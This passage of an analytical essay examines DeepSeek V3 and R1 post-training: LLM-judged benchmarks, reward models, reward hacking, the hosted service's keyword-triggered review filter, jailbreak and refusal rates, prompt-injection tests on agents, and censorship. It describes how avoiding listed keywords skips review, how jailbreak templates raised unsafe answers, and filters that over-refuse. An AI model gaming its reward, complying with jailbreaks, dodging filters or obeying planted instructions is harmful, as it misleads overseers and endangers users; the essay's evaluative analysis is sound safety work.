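V3 gained 9.3 points over V2.5 on Arena-Hard and 19.5 on AlpacaEval. (DeepSeek's text gives the Arena-Hard score as "over 86%", but its table has 85.5.) These gains are weak evidence for self-rewarding in particular, because V3 also had a much larger base model, new fine-tuning data and reasoning distilled from R1. The distillation probably helped on Arena-Hard, which includes coding and debugging prompts.

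Another weakness is that both benchmarks use a language model as the judge. DeepSeek trained V3 to score well with one language-model judge and then evaluated it with another. If the two judges share biases, V3's score can rise without its answers becoming more useful to people. V3 ties with Claude on Arena-Hard but leads it by 18 points on AlpacaEval. That pattern would fit a model that had learned to produce answers that language-model judges rate highly, or a real improvement in everyday writing. AlpacaEval does correct its scores for answer length, the best-known bias of this kind.

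R1's training stages allow a cleaner comparison. An earlier round of reinforcement learning, focused on reasoning, raised R1's AlpacaEval score from 50.1 to 55.8 but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 77.0 to 73.2. The last stage, which added general prompts and preference rewards, raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. Rewards from a model evidently can have a large effect on these benchmarks. But these results, too, do not show whether the answers improved or only became more appealing to the judges.

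### R1's helpfulness reward model

DeepSeek says that R1's reward models build on the V3 pipeline and use a similar mix of preference pairs and prompts. Its description of R1's helpfulness reward model is therefore the best available guide to what V3's reward model may have looked like.

The company collected pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions and had V3 judge each pair four times. The company randomly assigned the answers to positions A and B because judges can favour whichever comes first. It prompted V3 to write its own answer before comparing the two, then assess whether each was helpful, relevant, concise and, where needed, creative, and whether it missed anything important. The criteria did not include harm; R1 had a separate reward model for safety.

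V3 chose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts on each pair and kept only pairs with a score difference above 1. DeepSeek does not say how it turned verdicts into numbers. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, four verdicts that the same answer is slightly better would average exactly 1, and the pair would be dropped. DeepSeek also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. This left 66,000 pairs.

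The reward model has R1's architecture with an added output that produces a single number. DeepSeek trained it with a pairwise loss, which usually takes the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred answer and $r_l$ that of the rejected one. If the model gives them 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31. If it gives them 1 and 2, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores into the right order.

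R1's reward model outputs only a number, whereas V3's preference data included written reasoning, so DeepSeek did not carry over every part of the V3 design. The judging prompt used for R1 follows the format of Arena-Hard, one of the two benchmarks above, so R1 was trained on preference judgments that V3 generated under nearly the same instructions as the benchmark's judge. If DeepSeek did the same for V3, V3's Arena-Hard score is even weaker evidence of what users would prefer.

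### The evidence on reward hacking

In the V3 report, DeepSeek claims that rules resist reward hacking and that written reasoning makes the reward model less prone to it, but shows no training curves for either claim. DeepSeek is more candid in the R1 paper, where it says it avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to close each loophole would also have taken a lot of computation.

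DeepSeek had no alternative to preference rewards for general tasks, so it used them only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning. It found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In its plotted example, the helpfulness reward model's score keeps rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls.

That plot shows that ability can decline while the reward rises, but it does not prove that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward. Long training on general prompts might weaken programming skills even with a perfect reward. A more direct test would be to have people rate the answers as training went on and see whether their ratings fell while the reward rose, but DeepSeek does not report one. The short exposure seems to have prevented the decline in the released model, whose Codeforces rating rose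 from 1,746 to 2,029 over the last stage.

How far this applies to V3 is uncertain. V3's reward model may have been more robust because of the written reasoning. V3's post-training also took about an eighth of the GPU hours that R1's did, which left much less time for flaws in the reward model to be exploited. But DeepSeek used the V3 reward model to check free-form answers against references during reinforcement learning. For R1, it describes using V3 for such checks only when selecting fine-tuning data. A model trained against a judge can gradually learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts, which is less of a risk when the judge only filters finished answers.

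### Judges that write their own principles

DeepSeek returned to principles in April 2025, when Liu, Wang and colleagues asked in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* whether a reward model can write its own principles for each prompt. They cite Constitutional AI as the origin of handwritten principles.

A first experiment showed that principles helped more when they were filtered for quality. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles and 75.9 with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct judgments, it scored 77.8. Gemma 2, a smaller open model from Google, rose from 59.1 to 64.0 with its own principles and to 68.0 with the filtered ones. The filter used the right answers, which a judge would not have in practice, so the filtered scores show how much good principles could help.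 They also suggest that the content of V3's undisclosed "constitutional inputs" could have made a real difference.

The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to write better principles and named the result DeepSeek-GRM. For the tentacles poem, it might list the required ending, the rhyme and the imagery as criteria, criticize two poems on each, and give them 7 and 5 out of 10. They first fine-tuned the model on its own judgments, leaving out the wrong ones and any pairs it always judged correctly. Then they applied GRPO, using a fixed rule to train the model even on tasks like the poem, which no fixed rule can score. The reward was 1 if the model gave the highest score to the answer labeled as best, and −1 otherwise.

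DeepSeek-GRM can use more computation by judging the same answers several times with different principles and adding up the scores. A second reward model can discard the less reliable half of the judgments. Across four sets of benchmarks, the average score rose from 69.9 with one judgment to 71.0 with 32, and to 72.8 when the second model filtered them. GPT-4o scored 71.3. Without the principles, DeepSeek-GRM's single-judgment score fell to 67.5.

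DeepSeek-GRM scored at most 63.2 on a benchmark of answers with verifiable correctness, below the 66.7 of a conventional reward model that the researchers trained on the same base. Even with its long reasoning, R1 did worse on a sample of 300 RewardBench questions than a smaller DeepSeek model that had gone through only the first stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM only as a judge and left its use in reinforcement learning to future work. Because its principles change with every prompt, outsiders have no fixed list to inspect, as they would with a constitution.

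By 2026 DeepSeek had brought generative judges into its main training. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify but dropped reward models that output only a number. For other tasks, it prepared training data with rubrics (lists of grading criteria) and had the model evaluate answers in writing. The same network writes and judges the answers, and reinforcement learning trains both skills together.

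DeepSeek says this makes scoring "highly robust" and needs only a small set of human annotations, but it gives no measurements of robustness. If the writer and the judge share all their weights, they are likely to share blind spots, and taking more votes will not reveal them. The rubrics and the human annotations are the main outside check, and DeepSeek has published neither.

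## What the report leaves out about harmlessness, and what emerged in 2025 and 2026

Harmlessness training aims to keep a model from giving dangerous, abusive or illegal help. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* barely touches on it. In the full text, including references and appendices, the word "safety" appears once, as a column heading in the RewardBench table. "Harm" appears once, in the title of Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper in the reference list. No form of "refuse" or "refusal" appears, and neither does "red team".

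"Align" appears eight times in the report. Four uses are technical, such as lining up numbers before a chip adds them. The other four concern V3's behaviour. DeepSeek writes twice of aligning the model with human preferences and credits V3's voting with better alignment in the other two. People may well prefer safe answers, but DeepSeek does not say whether its preference data included any dangerous requests.

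None of the benchmark results for the finished V3 shows whether it refuses harmful requests. The stated limitations are the large number of GPUs recommended for running V3 and the speed of its output, and DeepSeek expects better hardware to solve both. Its plans for future research cover architecture, data, reasoning and evaluation, but not safety. The contributor list includes 18 people under "Business & Compliance" but doesn't describe their work.

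DeepSeek later supplied much of the missing information for R1, in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* that *Nature* published in September 2025.

| | V3 report | Revised R1 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of safety data | not given | 106,000 prompts for the reward model; 12,000 for reinforcement learning |
| Refusal policy | none | published only for the hosted service's filter |
| Safety reward | none described | separate reward model |
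| Written principles | mentioned, not published | labeling guidelines mentioned, not published |
| Red-teaming | none | 2,232 jailbreak templates |
| Safety results | none for V3's own answers | six public benchmarks and three in-house tests, covering R1 and V3 |

Meta had already published more about the safety of an open model of similar scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, released in July 2024, five months before V3, has a long section on it. Meta measured how often Llama 3 gave harmful answers and how often it refused harmless questions. Both rates are needed because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Meta's fine-tuning data therefore included both adversarial prompts and borderline ones, which sound dangerous but deserve an answer. Meta also tested whether the model helped people plan cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks, and released a separate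 safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. Its disclosure had gaps too, since its main safety benchmarks were internal and its charts did not name the competing models. DeepSeek used the largest Llama 3.1 model as a baseline for V3's abilities, but did not compare the two models' safety.

### R1's safety reward model

DeepSeek trained R1's safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with individually labeled answers. Comparing pairs of answers, as DeepSeek did for helpfulness, works less well for safety, because one of two recipes for poisonous gas can be better than the other while both are unacceptable. Labeling each answer separately allows both to be marked unacceptable.

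DeepSeek does not print the loss function for this model. A common choice is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[y \log \sigma(r) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(r))\big]$$

where $r$ is the model's score, $\sigma$ converts it to a probability that the answer is safe, and $y$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the answer really is safe and 2.13 if it is not, so confident mistakes cost the most.

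The labels followed "predefined safety guidelines" that DeepSeek has not published. The R1 paper's main text describes the data as single labeled answers, but an appendix says that both reward models learned from ranked responses.

Responses to safety prompts earned no reward for helpfulness, so a bare refusal could score as well as a careful explanation of the danger. This could have made R1 refuse too often, but in DeepSeek's tests the model alone refused only 5.6% of sensitive questions. The safety reward also had little time to affect the model, because DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning.

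It is unclear whether V3 had a similar reward. DeepSeek introduces R1's helpfulness and safety reward models by saying that they build on the V3 pipeline, which may mean that V3's training had a safety component. But the same remark mentions preference pairs, which the main text describes only for helpfulness, so the remark may not cover safety.

### The filter around DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek's official service has a risk control system outside the model. After each round of conversation, it checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If any match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a review prompt containing 11 safety standards. V3 writes an analysis and lists any standards the answer violates, and the system uses the result to decide whether to retract the exchange.

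V3 can therefore review its own answers. It may play along when a user presents a request for poisonous gas as a scene in a novel, but the review prompt gives it a new role and warns it about this kind of trick, so the review may catch what V3 missed when it answered.

The keyword step is a weak point because V3 never reviews a conversation if the user avoids every word on the list. DeepSeek has published the review prompt but not the list, so outsiders cannot estimate how often this happens.

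A person who downloads V3 gets the parameters without this system. DeepSeek recommends that developers build something similar, and the published prompt makes that easier. This advice is useful to a company running a public chatbot, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads V3 to misuse it, since that person has no reason to install a filter. Anyone can also fine-tune the weights to undo whatever safety training V3 received, a risk that DeepSeek acknowledges for R1.

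### DeepSeek's safety scores for V3

DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labeled each answer "safe" if it engaged with the question and warned about its risks, "rejected" if it only declined, and "unsafe" otherwise. DeepSeek says GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample.

It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It combined 2,232 jailbreak templates at random with the original questions. All figures in the table are percentages of answers.

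| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe with jailbreak | Refused with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
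| o1 (December 2024) | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

On direct questions, V3 by itself was safer than GPT-4o but less safe than Qwen2.5, Claude and o1. Jailbreaks doubled its unsafe answers but raised its refusals by less than one percentage point, so they rarely prompted V3 to refuse. The closed models' results include any filters their developers run, which makes the comparison with V3 uneven. Qwen2.5 is the fairest comparison because its weights are also open, and it was safer than V3 both with and without jailbreaks.

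The risk control system cut V3's unsafe answers to direct questions from about 197 to 59, a fall of 12.3 percentage points. Refusals rose by 17.3 points and safe answers fell from 74.3% to 69.3%, so the system also blocked some acceptable answers. How often it does this in ordinary conversations is unknown, because every question in the test concerned a sensitive subject.

With the filter on, V3 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to direct questions. DeepSeek does not explain why, but one possible reason is that long jailbreak templates contain more of the listed keywords and so trigger a review more often.

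DeepSeek's summary can make the models seem safer than they are without the filter. The company says that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal and criminal behaviour, but without the filter R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those questions, more than any other model in the test, compared with 6.6% with the filter. For V3, the filter cut the rate in this category from 17.3% to 3.2%.

V3 averaged 96.3 out of 100 across six public benchmarks with risk control, the highest average in DeepSeek's comparison, and 91.5 without it, below GPT-4o's 92.2. But DeepSeek gives a separate score without risk control for only one of the six, HarmBench, where V3 scored 67.0 instead of 96.0. Both averages use the same scores for the other five.

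DeepSeek also replaced HarmBench's original grading model with GPT-4o because it found the original, a smaller model, unreliable. It attributes much of R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. These are less alarming than requests about weapons, but they cannot explain everything. In HarmBench's standard text set, 100 of the 400 prompts concern copyright. If DeepSeek used that set, a model that failed all of them would lose 25 points, but V3 on its own lost 33 and R1 on its own lost 65.

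R1's HarmBench score rises from 35.0 to 58.0 when the grader does not see its chain of thought, so some of the harmful material appears only in the reasoning. V3 does not produce a separate reasoning section, so it lacks this source of risk.

A third in-house test used 9,330 questions in 50 languages. V3 scored 75.3% alone and 86.5% with its risk-control filter, against 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek awarded five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, so V3 got most of the points whenever the filter blocked an answer. A model that refused every question would score 80%, more than V3 scored alone.

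### Outside tests

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović, Patel and colleagues also compared R1 with V3 on HarmBench and found R1 more willing to give harmful answers, which matches the direction of DeepSeek's own results. They also found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on other models, so a weakly protected model can make other models less safe too.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 (the May 2025 update to R1) and V3.1 (a successor to V3), but not the original V3. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agents, which carry out tasks for a user, by planting malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents built on R1-0528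 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions.

CAISI is part of a government that treats DeepSeek as a strategic rival, so its choice of tests and comparisons deserves scrutiny. But its jailbreak result is close to the 85.9% that DeepSeek measured for the original R1. Neither figure applies to V3, which was much less vulnerable than R1 in DeepSeek's test.

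### Censorship and Chinese rules

Some of the 11 standards in the review prompt go beyond preventing harm. One requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Others prohibit explaining how to bypass network restrictions, "denying existing regulations" and glorifying "counter-mainstream culture". These instructions let V3 act as a political censor as well as a safety reviewer. The instructions apply to the hosted service, however, and do not show what is in the weights.

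There is better evidence about the weights of models related to V3. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Retraining would have been unnecessary if the censorship had been only in DeepSeek's filter, because running the weights elsewhere would have removed it. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models it tested repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

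Some of R1's political behaviour could come from the training examples it shares with V3. But DeepSeek also added new data and rewards for R1, so only tests of V3 could show how much censorship V3's weights contain.

Chinese law gave DeepSeek a reason to test for both kinds of content. Since August 2023, public generative AI services in China have had to follow rules against illegal content and uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard from February 2024 calls for providers to check this with two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that a service should refuse and one that it should answer. The refusal rate should be at least 95% for the first bank and no more than 5% for the second.

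These requirements make it unlikely that DeepSeek ignored safety when it launched V3 as a public service. But they apply to the service as a whole, and a provider can meet them partly with keyword lists and filters, so compliance is weak evidence about how V3 was trained.

### Safety in the V3.2 and V4 reports

The detail in the revised R1 paper did not become standard for DeepSeek. The V3.2 report of December 2025 names reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment as parts of reinforcement learning, but does not list safety among its specialist domains.

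*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no section on safety in its table of contents. DeepSeek does not list all of V4's specialists, so it could still have trained one for safety, and its unpublished grading rubrics could also cover harm.

V4 can also perform side tasks for a chatbot, such as deciding whether a question needs a web search or writing a title for the conversation. None of the tasks DeepSeek lists involves checking whether a request is dangerous. If the hosted service still has a risk control system, it presumably runs separately from the model, as it did for R1.

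### Did DeepSeek train V3 to be safe?

The simplest explanation for the omission is that DeepSeek did safety training and did not describe it. V3 alone gave safe answers to about three quarters of the sensitive questions, usually with a warning about the risks. A model trained only to continue text would be unlikely to do that so consistently. DeepSeek had also used safety data to train its earlier general models, so it knew how. The V3 report also leaves out many ordinary details, such as the GRPO settings and the share of each domain in the fine-tuning data, so its lack of safety figures is not unusual.

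The jailbreak results are the main reason to think DeepSeek did little harmlessness training. Developers commonly train models on adversarial prompts so that they keep refusing when users try to get around their refusals, and V3 seldom kept refusing. DeepSeek also had less reason to train the model itself to refuse if a filter outside the model could make its own service acceptable.

V3's caution could have come from other models. The answers that DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote for V3's fine-tuning could have included warnings and refusals, which V3 could have picked up without any new safety data. The OpenAI answers in V3's pre-training data may also have included refusals.

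DeepSeek trained R1 with a dedicated safety reward and documented it, yet R1 on its own was less safe than V3 on both direct questions and jailbreaks. A description of safety training is therefore a poor guide to its effect. V3's fine-tuning data most likely included some safety examples, new or inherited, but DeepSeek probably did little to prepare the model for deliberate attacks. The published evidence is not enough to determine how many of those examples DeepSeek wrote for the purpose.

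DeepSeek's best defence is that the V3 report is an engineering paper about a model anyone can examine. Users of a closed model must trust the developer's safety figures or test it through a service that may filter the results. With V3, researchers can run the model on their own machines, try any attack and publish what they find. The recommended setup for generating answers uses 320 GPUs, but a slower copy for testing needs far fewer.

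Open weights make V3's behaviour easier to check, but they do not reveal which examples or rules produced it. Outside testing also usually starts after release, when DeepSeek can no longer recall downloaded copies. DeepSeek published the 17.6% and 36.4% figures nine months after V3's release, in a paper about a different model. If it had published them in December 2024, developers would have known from the start that V3 needed a filter.
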